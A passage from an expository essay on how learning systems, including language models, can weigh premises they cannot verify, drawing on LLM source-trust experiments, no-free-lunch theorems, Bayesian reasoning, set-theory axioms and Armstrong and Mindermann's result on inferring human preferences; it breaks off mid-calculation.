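# How a Learning System Can Tell Reliable Axioms from Unreliable Ones It Cannot Check Directly

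## What counts as an axiom for a learning system, and why some cannot be checked

A learning system is anything that draws conclusions about new cases from old ones, such as a scientist, a statistical program, or a large language model, which is a program that learns from a large amount of text how text continues. Every such system reasons from premises, which are statements it does not derive from anything else. The most basic premises are usually called axioms, both in mathematics and outside it. A premise is reliable if there is a reason to expect it to be true that does not rest on the premise itself. It is easy to tell reliable premises from unreliable ones when someone can look up the answer, but nobody can do that for many of the premises in everyday use.

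A language model's training text may contain both the sentence "this newspaper is trustworthy" and its denial, but the model still has to produce an answer when the newspaper contradicts another source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) created such conflicts by giving 13 language models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a social media user or a private individual. Because everything was fictional, the models could not have learned in training which table was correct. The researchers then measured how far the probability of each answer shifted when they added the source labels.

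The shifts followed a consistent order, with government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both institutional sources above both kinds of individual. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still gave it a low probability, as low as 0.2 percent in two cases. The models were mostly small, openly available ones from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models. But their answers relied on a premise that no prompt had stated, roughly that institutions are more accurate than individuals.

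### Premises that nobody wrote down

Many of a learner's premises are like this. Some are part of its design. For example, a program that can only fit straight lines assumes that the relation it is learning is straight, whatever the data. Others are in the prior probabilities, which are the system's degrees of confidence before it has any evidence. Still others come from the data, and explaining how this happens in language models requires a short account of how developers train them.

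In pretraining, the model processes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that this procedure optimizes for predicting the text, not for accuracy about the world the text describes. A false internal picture of the world would therefore serve well if it predicted the text better than a true one.

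Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, on more specialised text or on human ratings. With ratings, people score the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the scores, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth can become a goal at this stage, since raters can reward truthful answers. That seems right, but raters reward answers they believe are true, and on questions they cannot check, those answers may be false.

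A learning system can pick up a premise about which sources to trust from data that never states it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. Other training texts linked these aliases to names, and each carried one of two tags, which were also random strings. One tag appeared only on texts that agreed with the questions and answers, and the other only on texts that did not. The researchers then trained the model on new linking texts with both tags, but without any questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better when the text had carried the tag previously used for the consistent texts. The researchers describe this as the model internalising those texts more,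 meaning that it treated their content as true when answering related questions. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it can only have come from the earlier round of training, because the tags had no meaning of their own.

A model may be able to draw distinctions that its answers don't show. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers told models to disregard untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if nothing better was available. Every model they tested erred more than 35 percent of the time, and most almost always repeated the untrustworthy information. The models did much better when they had to choose between a good source and a bad one that contradicted each other, which suggests that they could tell the two apart but copied the bad information anyway in the first task. This is one reason researchers also study a model's activations, the long lists of intermediate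 numbers it computes while processing text. They train simple classifiers, called probes, on these activations to detect properties such as whether a statement is true.

### Why a learner cannot justify all its premises first

No system can justify every premise before using it, because a justification consists of further statements, which need justifying in turn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Infinitism in Epistemology* distinguishes three forms the resulting chain can take: it can go on forever without repeating itself (infinitism), return to an earlier statement (coherentism), or stop at statements that get their standing from something other than further reasons (foundationalism). The problem dates back at least to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

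Most philosophers have rejected the endless chain of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates the worry with a bag of sugar that Anne borrows from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain has a last lender, that person supplied the sugar and now has one bag fewer. If the chain never ends, Anne has gained a bag and nobody has lost one. Justification that each belief borrows from the next looks just as suspicious. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, writing about chains of existence rather than of reasons, replies that every link in such a chain has an explanation, and only the presence of the whole chain lacks one. Even if the reply also works for reasons, it does little for a machine with finite memory, which could at most produce the next reason whenever someone asked for it.

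Circular justification has the opposite fault of being too easy to build, since a careful liar's story is also consistent. The remaining option is to stop at some belief without justifying it further, but the usual stopping places are not obviously safe either. In the essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. That belief rests on thousands of past sunrises, and therefore on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. One might defend that assumption with Occam's razor, the rule of using the simplest theory that fits the facts. But if the reason to trust the razor is that it has worked so far, the argument again assumes that the future will resemble the past.

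### The no-free-lunch argument

The same difficulty has a mathematical version, which a small case shows in full. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal each morning for three days and tries to predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N) from the earlier days' results alone. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. A prediction rule must give an answer for each of seven possible records (nothing yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT, NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. Here is how many of the three predictions are correct under three of these rules, where the two rules based on the previous day's result predict T on the first morning.

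| History | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| TTN | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTN | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| NNT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NNN | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each of the other 125 rules also makes a total of 12 correct predictions across the eight histories. For any given rule, the pattern of hits and misses determines the history. The first prediction and whether it was right give the first day, which gives the second prediction, and so on. The eight patterns of hits and misses therefore match the eight histories one to one. Every rule is perfect in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three and wrong throughout in one. On average, it is right half the time, as a coin flip would be.

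David Wolpert, who proved general theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. His conclusion also covers the methods scientists use to choose between algorithms, such as cross-validation, which tests each algorithm on data held back from training. He argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that scientists' preference for cross-validation must itself correspond to a bias towards certain prior probabilities.

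The weak point in this argument is its average, which counts all eight histories as equally probable. That assumes the past carries no information about the future, since TTT and TTN remain equally probable even after two tasty days. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert has assumed a universe in which learning is impossible and has given no reason to think ours is like it. They keep a weaker result that needs no averaging, which is that any rule that uses only data does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in leaning that determines where it will succeed.

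Their own solution is to treat many standard methods as taking two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user chooses for the problem. Learning theory can then show that a method makes good use of the data given that model. This justification answers the charge that cross-validation is no better than its reverse, but it is relative to the model, and the choice of model is still a premise.

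### Five reasons why a premise resists checking

Some axioms go unchecked only because checking them would take too much work. A question-answering system that draws on a newspaper's archive relies on the premise that the articles are mostly accurate. An editor could check any one article against witnesses and documents, but nobody is going to check them all.

A fact may also be latent, meaning that a given party can only infer it. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, mention medical records, which list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely confirm that a patient does not have it. Whether an unlisted patient has the disease is latent for a program that learns from the records alone, but observable for a doctor with a good test.

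A premise can also be impossible to check because rival premises fit the evidence equally well, a problem called underdetermination. In the extreme case, the rivals fit all possible evidence. Bertrand Russell's example is the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, with everyone already remembering a longer past. No observation is more probable on the ordinary view of the past than on this hypothesis. Much more often, the rivals fit only the data so far, because any finite record contains many patterns that continue in different ways.

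In mathematics, a statement is independent of a theory if the theory's axioms prove neither the statement nor its negation. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many real numbers there are, which is independent of the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) if those axioms are consistent. Ben-David and colleagues found a case within learning theory. Their learner sees only positive examples of an unknown category and must name a category from a fixed list, without making random choices. Each category on the list is either a single point or an infinite set A plus one extra point. After seeing many points of A, the learner misses nearly all of the category if it names a single point, and risks including the wrong extra point if it names A plus one. Whether any rule can avoid both errors depends on how large an infinite set A is, and for some choices of A the standard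 axioms don't determine the answer. A learner that can choose at random succeeds whatever the size of A.

Value judgements are hard to check for another reason. If raters reward a model's answers for being helpful, concise and truthful, somebody has to decide how much each quality counts, and no measurement of the answers will show that the decision was correct. The regress also applies to values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle argued that desire would be pointless if everything good were good only as a means to some further good, so there must be a highest good that people want for its own sake.

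Some of these obstacles are more serious than others. When a direct check is too expensive or too slow, there is still plenty of room for indirect evidence. When rival axioms fit all possible evidence equally well, only their prior probabilities can separate them. An independent statement cannot be proved or disproved from the accepted axioms, and it is debatable whether anything else could count as evidence for or against it. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any facts for value judgements to get right.

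### What evidence does to a premise

Bayes's rule gives indirect evidence an exact form. For a statement H and a piece of evidence E, it reads

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. Suppose a source is either reliable, with 90 percent of its claims true, or careless, with 50 percent true, and the two are equally probable at the start, so the odds that it is reliable are 1 to 1. If a reader checks one claim and finds it true, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, the odds become 1.8 to 1, and the probability that the source is reliable rises from 50 to about 64 percent. After three true claims the odds are 1.8³, or about 5.8 to 1, and the probability is about 85 percent, assuming that each kind of source gets its claims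 right or wrong independently of one another. A false claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so one false claim after those three lowers the odds to about 1.2 to 1, close to where they started.

A source that prints "this source is trustworthy" barely changes the odds that it is reliable, because a careless source is about as likely to print that as a reliable one, making the likelihood ratio close to 1. A competitor's denial is equally weak evidence if the competitor would have issued it anyway, and so is a word-for-word copy of an earlier claim if people copy false claims as often as true ones. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse their models' preference for the more credible one, which looks like a mistake by this reasoning. In the oatmeal example, all eight histories are equally probable, so each past morning has a likelihood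 ratio of exactly 1 for the next, and no rule can predict the next morning better than a coin flip.

Checking a premise directly gives a likelihood ratio far from 1, because the result of a good check is much more probable if the premise is true than if it is false. When no such check is available, the question is what else can make the ratio differ from 1.

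## Judging a premise by its consequences

A successful prediction can make the likelihood ratio differ from 1. Even when we can't check an axiom directly, we may be able to check statements it implies. If these turn out true more often than they would if the axiom were false, the axiom gains support. Natural scientists have long tested their hypotheses this way. Mathematicians adopted the method later, because for centuries their axioms seemed too obvious to need it.

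### From obvious results to less obvious axioms

On 9 March 1907 Russell gave the Cambridge Mathematical Club a paper on what he called the regressive method. Textbooks lay down premises and deduce theorems from them. According to a passage reproduced in the online notes *The epistemological priority of mathematical principles typically precedes their logical priority*, Russell thought this was the right way to present mathematics but mostly not the order in which people come to know it. Hardly anyone doubts that 2 + 2 = 4, but the logical principles that imply it are hard to find and much less certain. A mathematician should therefore start from the evident results, work back to premises that would yield them, and deduce the results again as a check. In *The Philosophical Importance of Mathematical Logic*, Russell recommended working in the same direction on problems of analysis in general.

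Russell and Alfred North Whitehead stated the criterion more fully in *Principia Mathematica* (1910) while defending the axiom of reducibility, a technical assumption that few readers found obvious. They required that many nearly certain statements follow from an axiom and that nothing probably false does. They also required that there be no known, equally plausible way for the nearly certain statements to be true if the axiom were false. This last condition corresponds to the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The axiom of reducibility did badly on it, since Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s that a simpler system could support the same mathematics without the axiom.

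In *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, Gödel (1947) applied the idea to the continuum hypothesis, then an open question. He suspected, correctly, that the standard axioms of set theory could not settle it. Since he believed that those axioms describe a definite reality in which the hypothesis is either true or false, he concluded that the description was incomplete and needed new axioms. He thought a better understanding of the concept of set might show that a new axiom has to hold. Even without this "intrinsic necessity", he argued, mathematicians could judge an axiom by its success, above all by its verifiable consequences, meaning statements that they can also prove without the axiom but whose proofs are much simpler and easier to find with it.

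Gödel's example was the use of the real numbers to prove theorems about whole numbers, which mathematicians can often confirm later by elementary methods. One such theorem is the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread among large numbers. Mathematicians first proved it in 1896 using calculus and complex numbers, and Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published elementary proofs in 1949, two years after Gödel's essay. Gödel thought an axiom with enough consequences of this kind would deserve acceptance in the same sense as a well-established physical theory.

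Philosophers now call the two kinds of support intrinsic (the axiom seems evident, or seems to follow from the concept of set) and extrinsic (it yields results that people can check, or that unify a great deal). Set theorists give extrinsic support for the old axioms as well as for the new ones. *Believing the Axioms. I* (Maddy, 1988) shows this by collecting the arguments they have given for each standard axiom. Some defend even the axiom that sets with the same members are identical, which is close to a definition, by citing its simplicity and convenience. The philosopher George Boolos defended another standard axiom, replacement, on the grounds that it has many desirable consequences and apparently no undesirable ones.

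### How much ten successes are worth

Suppose an axiom implies ten statements that mathematicians can check by other means. Each has a probability of 0.99 if the axiom is true, with the remaining 0.01 allowing for mistakes in the derivation or the check, and a probability of 0.5 if a rival axiom is true instead. If all ten turn out true, the likelihood ratio is

(0.99 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.98¹⁰ ≈ 926.

Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the rival would end up almost undecided. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so nine successes and one failure give a combined likelihood ratio of only about 9.4.

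The ratio of 926 depends on the results being much less probable under the rival. If each statement had a probability of 0.95 under the rival, ten successes would give a ratio of only about 1.5. The calculation also assumes that the ten results are independent under each axiom. If nine of them follow trivially from the first, checking those nine adds no evidence and the ratio stays near 2. If the rival gives every result the same probability as the axiom does, the ratio stays at 1 no matter how many results are checked.

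The old axioms already prove what Gödel called an axiom's verifiable consequences, so these hold whether the new axiom is true or false. A reasoner who could see everything that follows from the old axioms would already give them a probability of 1 and would learn nothing from confirming them. They are evidence only for someone who doesn't yet know their proofs from the old axioms, but no real mathematician knows them all. Checking the new axiom's consequences can reveal that it leads to false results, as a contradictory axiom would. Passing many checks is therefore a good reason to think an axiom safe, but a weaker reason to prefer it to another safe axiom. This reasoning also assumes that one can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, which requires its own theory.

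### Four cases from set theory

Evident axioms can be false. Maddy gives the example of unrestricted comprehension, the idea that every property determines a set. It seems only to explain the word "set", and Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic relied on a version of it. In 1901 Russell found that it leads to a contradiction, which was enough to refute it, whatever intrinsic support it had. The axiom implies that there is a set R of everything that is not a member of itself, but R would then be a member of itself if and only if it were not.

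Most of what Frege had derived was nevertheless sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principia Mathematica* entry, later logicians isolated a consistent part of his system that still yields the basic laws of arithmetic. Gödel denied that the paradox was a problem for set theory. He argued that mathematicians work with sets built up step by step from given objects such as the whole numbers, and that this had never led to a contradiction. He attributed the paradox to a different notion, on which a set results from dividing everything that exists into two groups. He may be right, but the distinction was much easier to draw after Russell's discovery.

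An axiom can also look promising because it continues a successful series. In the 1960s set theorists studied maps from the universe of all sets into a part of it. These maps move some sets to others but preserve the truth of every statement in the language of set theory. The more closely the part resembles the whole, the stronger the axiom that such a map exists, and the larger the infinite numbers it implies. *Believing the Axioms. II* (Maddy, 1988) describes how William Reinhardt took the series to its limit by asking whether the part could be the whole universe. The infinite numbers such a map would require are now called Reinhardt cardinals. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that no such map exists if the axiom of choice holds. Set theorists retreated to slightly weaker axioms, a habit Maddy calls "one step back from disaster". Some admitted that the axioms closest to the refuted one seemed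 likely to be inconsistent too, because they differed from it only in what looked like a technicality.

The axiom of choice has a better record. For any collection of non-empty sets, it guarantees a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. Ernst Zermelo used it in 1904 to prove that every set can be ordered so that each non-empty subset has a first member, and many mathematicians objected. He replied in 1908 that they had been using the principle for years without noticing, which he took as a sign that it was self-evident. Maddy reports that this was true of three leading French critics, Baire, Borel and Lebesgue. Zermelo also listed seven theorems that he thought nobody could prove without it.

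Bartel van der Waerden's textbook *Modern Algebra* (1930) made heavy use of the axiom of choice. Dutch colleagues persuaded him to leave it out of the second edition in 1937, but the remaining algebra was so limited that other algebraists protested, and he restored the axiom in the third edition in 1950. This shows that the axiom is useful, but leaves open whether it is therefore true. The axiom also implies that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Most mathematicians respond by giving up the intuition that every piece must have a volume.

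Projective determinacy is the strongest case for extrinsic support, because for about two decades it had almost no other kind. It concerns games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, producing an infinite sequence that represents a real number. The first player wins if this number belongs to a set A chosen beforehand, and otherwise the second player wins. Mathematicians call A determined if one player has a strategy that wins whatever the other does. The axiom of choice implies that some sets are not determined. Projective determinacy is the claim that all projective sets are. These are the sets that can be built from simple sets by repeatedly projecting a set onto a lower dimension, like a shadow, and taking everything outside a set. Yiannis Moschovakis, one of the main supporters of projective determinacy, wrote that "no one claims direct intuitions" about it.

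Maddy describes several kinds of evidence for this axiom and a slightly stronger version of it. The axiom implies that every projective set has a well-defined length, which many mathematicians had hoped was true. It also extends a pattern in the projective sets, which form levels with two sides each. By the 1930s mathematicians knew that a useful property called reduction belongs to one side at the first level and to the other at the second. In a 1967 talk, John Addison discussed whether reduction would stay on the second level's side at the third level, as a rival axiom implies, or continue to switch sides, the possibility Gödel and a majority favoured. About a month later, mathematicians showed that determinacy implies the switching.

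Moschovakis had already tried to prove the next switch, but one step of his argument didn't hold. Assuming determinacy made that step work. The resulting argument also works at the lowest level, where it needs only a form of determinacy that the standard axioms prove. At that level it gives a new and simpler proof of a theorem from 1923.

The new proof of the old theorem is a check of the kind Gödel wanted. The switching pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, since the standard axioms cannot settle whether it holds. Determinacy agreed with what experts had expected, but they could all have been mistaken. In the 1980s, however, Donald Martin and John Steel derived determinacy for projective sets from an axiom, proposed for unrelated reasons, about very large infinite numbers. Anyone who accepts that axiom must also accept determinacy for projective sets. How much such agreement between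 premises should count is a question about coherence.

### Who decides which consequences are good

Mathematicians disagree about which of these consequences are welcome. V = L, the rival axiom in Addison's talk, is roughly the claim that every set can be defined in stages from earlier sets. It settles many questions that the standard axioms leave open, including the continuum hypothesis, and its supporters call it simple and safe. Maddy reports that the group of set theorists she studied rejected it, partly because it implies that some quite simple sets have no well-defined length. They counted this as a defect and the opposite result as a merit of projective determinacy. Both judgments relied on the premise that badly behaved sets ought to be complicated, which someone who began with V = L would have no reason to accept. According to Maddy, the premise comes from experience of working with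 sets, not from the concept of a set or from any check.

One reply is to count only results that both sides can check, such as calculations with whole numbers. Gödel pointed out that axioms asserting the existence of larger infinite numbers settle additional questions about whole-number equations. For instance, such an axiom may imply that a certain equation has no solutions, and a computer could refute the axiom by finding one. V = L settles no questions about whole numbers that the standard axioms leave open, so these tests can't count for or against it. But a supporter of V = L can also expect the computer to find no solution, since an axiom about large infinities may be consistent without being true. The likelihood ratio then stays close to 1, so the tests do little to separate the axioms. Counting only what everyone can check therefore avoids most of the dispute about taste but also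 excludes most of the evidence.

Russell's method suggests instead that the results need only be more certain than the axiom they support. A mathematician can be surer of a large body of working algebra than of any principle about infinite collections, and Zermelo argued that mathematicians should judge principles by the science that uses them. This works well for the axiom of choice, because people with no stake in set theory valued its results. It works less well for determinacy, since most of the people who liked its consequences had proposed the axiom themselves.

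Maddy distinguishes ten forms of extrinsic evidence, including predicting results that mathematicians later prove, giving new proofs of old theorems, and explanatory power. She finds that they roughly match forms of evidence that physical scientists accept. She would like to show why such evidence leads towards truth, but notes that philosophers of science have mostly described it without explaining why it works. The comparison shows that mathematicians are no worse off than physicists, but not that either group's standards are right. A learning system that adopts those standards therefore also adopts the unchecked premise that they are right.

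### Which premise to blame for a false prediction

A failed prediction doesn't show which premise is false. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist derives a prediction from a hypothesis together with many other assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. If the prediction is false, at least one of these is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that people can keep believing any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

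The set theory cases fit this description. Kunen derived his contradiction from Reinhardt's proposal and the axiom of choice together. Set theorists dropped the proposal, but they could have dropped choice instead, and whether the proposal is consistent without choice is still an open question. Determinacy for all sets also contradicts choice. Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus, who proposed determinacy in 1962, kept both axioms by suggesting that determinacy holds only within a smaller universe of sets.

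The philosopher Jon Dorling argued in 1979 that when a prediction fails, Bayes's rule can often identify which premise to doubt, even where logic can't. One of his examples is the Moon, which appears to speed up very slightly over the centuries. In the 1850s the astronomer John Couch Adams showed that gravity, as astronomers had applied it, accounted for only about half of this effect. The calculation relied on Newton's theory (T) and on an auxiliary assumption (H) that tides don't significantly influence the effect. The following numbers are close to Dorling's. Before the discrepancy appeared, T has a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.6, independently of each other. If both are true, the observed value is impossible. If H is false, the observed value has a probability of 0.05, whether or not T is true. If T is false but H is true, the observed value has a probability of 0.001,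 because no known alternative to Newton's theory gives reason to expect it.

| Combination | Probability before | Probability of the observation | Product | Product if a rival to T predicts the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and H true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only T true | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Only H true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.03 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
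| Total | 1 | | 0.02006 | 0.05 |

Dividing each product by the total gives the new probabilities. The probability of Newton's theory falls only slightly, from 0.9 to about 0.897, while that of the assumption about tides falls from 0.6 to about 0.003. This agrees with astronomers' later conclusion that friction from the tides slows the Earth's rotation and so makes the Moon seem to speed up.

The last column changes only the probability of the observation when H is true, setting it to 0.5 on the assumption that a rival to Newton's theory exists. T then falls from 0.9 to 0.36, while H stays at 0.6. Something similar happened with Mercury, whose orbit also departed slightly from Newtonian predictions. Astronomers looked for an unseen planet that would explain it, as Neptune, discovered in 1846, had explained the irregular orbit of Uranus. They never found one, and in 1915 Einstein's theory of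 gravity gave the right figure without one.

Dorling's method therefore requires a good list of alternatives. Before 1915, an astronomer who followed the rule perfectly would have gone on blaming an unseen planet for Mercury's orbit, because nobody had yet thought of general relativity. A learning system has the same problem whenever the hypotheses it considers leave out the true alternative to one of its premises.

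### Premises that share credit they did not earn

Judging a premise by its successful predictions has a similar defect. If Newton's theory predicts an eclipse on a certain day, so does Newton's theory combined with the claim that the Moon contains gold. A simple view of evidence holds that a premise gains support whenever its predictions come true. On that view, the eclipse supports the whole combination, including the claim about gold.

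Bayes's rule makes this more precise. Suppose a theory T has a probability of 0.2 and an unrelated claim X has a probability of 0.5, so their combination has a probability of 0.1. The eclipse is certain if T is true and has a probability of 0.25 if T is false, so its overall probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. After the eclipse, T rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the combination rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, both by a factor of 2.5. But X by itself stays at 0.5. The combination gained only because T did, so it would be a mistake to attribute its gain to each of its parts.

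That mistake is easy to make when nobody knows which parts of a premise the prediction needs. In 1978 Martin proved an early part of projective determinacy, but he had to assume one of the axioms slightly weaker than Reinhardt's. Maddy reports that this success made set theorists less wary of the axiom, which many had suspected was inconsistent. A few years later Martin and Steel proved much more determinacy from a far weaker assumption. Martin's 1978 result had not needed the extra strength of the earlier axiom, so it gave no reason to believe in that extra strength.

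Mathematicians can check how much of a premise a result needs by finding the weakest premise that still gives the result. Sometimes they can even derive the premise back from the result, as Leo Harrington did in 1978 for the lowest level of projective determinacy, which shows that the result needs the whole premise. Similarly, Harvey Friedman showed that nobody could prove determinacy for a simpler class of sets, the Borel sets, without the axiom of replacement, so when Martin proved it in 1975, the result counted partly in favor of replacement.

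A language model's premises are harder to separate in this way because they are spread over its weights, and no list shows which of them a correct answer depended on. A model may answer many questions well because of only some of its premises, and its record alone isn't enough to identify which ones.

### When rivals predict the same observations

The remaining failure, underdetermination, has no remedy of this kind when the rivals fit all possible evidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a view of science on this problem in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, where "observable" means visible to unaided human senses under suitable conditions. The moons of Jupiter are observable because a traveller could see them up close, but electrons are not. According to van Fraassen, a scientist who accepts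 a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate. On this view, the success of a theory of electrons supports its claims about visible things, such as tracks in a cloud chamber, but the scientist can still doubt that electrons exist.

Probability theory supports part of this view. Every true theory is empirically adequate, but a false one can be too, so a theory can never be more likely to be true than to be adequate. No observation can favour a theory over the hypothesis that everything observable happens as if that theory were true.

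Realists reply that a theory's success does support its claims about the unobservable. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. The hypothesis that things happen "as if" there were electrons fits the evidence, but all its predictions come from the theory of electrons, and it gives no explanation of its own for why they come true. Realists therefore give it a low prior probability. Van Fraassen answered that scientists abandon theories that fail, so the survivors are bound to be successful, just as the mice that survive are those that run from cats. This explains well why a theory fits the data scientists used to select it, but less well why it succeeds with new kinds of phenomena, which played no part in the selection.

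The no-miracles argument also depends on how many false theories were considered. Suppose that one of 1,000 candidate theories is true and certain to have striking success, and that each false one has a 5 percent chance of it. About 50 false theories will then succeed alongside the true one, so a successful theory has only about a 2 percent chance of being true, even though a true theory is 20 times as likely to succeed as a false one. In 1981, Larry Laudan pointed to past theories that were successful in their time but that scientists now think false, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. Realists reply that the best current theories have passed far more demanding tests. Either way, inferring that a theory is true because it fits the observations requires prior probabilities that the observations did not supply.

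### Preferences that behaviour cannot reveal

Van Fraassen's caution makes little difference to a physicist who only needs to predict what will be visible. But a system sometimes needs to know the hidden fact to decide what to do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a machine that watches people and tries to work out what they want so that it can help them. Because people make systematic mistakes, the machine has to infer both a reward function and a planner, neither of which it can observe. The reward function gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skill and biases.

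Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the machine already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They prove in one line that every reward function is compatible with that behaviour. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the person's actual behaviour whatever the reward function is.

A person who always chooses tea over coffee may value tea and pick what they value most, value coffee and always pick what they value least, or value neither and drink tea out of habit. All three explanations predict that the person will keep choosing tea, so each new choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two of them. But a machine designed to help should bring tea under the first, coffee under the second, and either under the third. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm by regret, which is the value of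 the best course of action minus the value of the one the machine takes. Using an earlier theorem, they show that for any course of action there is a reward function, compatible with the person's behaviour, under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

Many no-free-lunch results, like the one about predicting oatmeal, lose their force once a learner may assume that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this works here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and look at three odd explanations of a person's behaviour:

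- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person values *not* doing what they do, and fails perfectly.

A short program can construct each of these three explanations from the behaviour alone. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot rule them out. It also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If one reverses both what the person values and how the planner responds to values, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

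These results hold for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable programming languages, in which reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers takes little code. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would already need to know which explanation is sensible.

They also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations are much more complex than the odd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. In one experiment they cite, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of every such bias. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, though people disagree about this across cultures and sometimes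 change their minds.

The theorem also applies to asking people what they want, because answering a question is behaviour. A person who says "I want tea" may be reporting a preference or systematically misreporting one, and the machine needs a premise about honesty and self-knowledge to tell which. Evidence about how a brain produces its choices might narrow the options, since the theorem treats a planner only as a mapping from rewards to actions. But the machine would still need a premise connecting a particular brain process with wanting.

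Yet people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would have to start with some of these assumptions, because it could not learn them from behaviour alone, however long it watched people.

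## Assigning probabilities to axioms that can be neither proved nor refuted

In an online discussion of AI safety engineering, one participant asked how an artificial general intelligence would choose which independent axioms to accept. If its designers gave it a fixed list, it could not adopt a new axiom that later discoveries supported. Another participant replied that the choice hardly matters, because disputed axioms such as the axiom of choice concern infinite sets, which nobody can build. That may be true of the axiom of choice, but a system has a similar problem whenever it relies on a general law, because it can check only finitely many of the infinitely many cases the law covers.

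One option is for the system to assign such a premise a probability, rather than accept or reject it, and revise that probability as evidence comes in. This requires a prior probability for a statement that nobody can prove or refute, and a short calculation shows how much the result depends on that prior.

### A law that has passed every check

Suppose a law says that every object of some kind passes a certain test. Someone has checked n objects, and all of them passed. Let p be the success rate, so that each object passes with probability p, independently of the others. Someone who knows nothing about p might choose a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to equal ranges of p between 0 and 1. The probability of n passes in a row is then the average of pⁿ over all values of p:

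∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

After 99 passes, the probability that the next object also passes is (1/101)/(1/100), or about 0.99. But the law itself, that p is exactly 1, still has a probability of zero, because the uniform prior gives positive probability only to ranges of values. No likelihood ratio can raise a probability of zero. The probability that all of the next n objects pass therefore falls toward zero as n grows. It is 1/2 for the next 100 objects and 1/100 for the next 9,900.

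Now suppose the prior reserves a probability of 0.1 for "always" and spreads the remaining 0.9 uniformly. After 99 passes, the probability of the law is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/100) = 0.1 / 0.109 ≈ 0.92.

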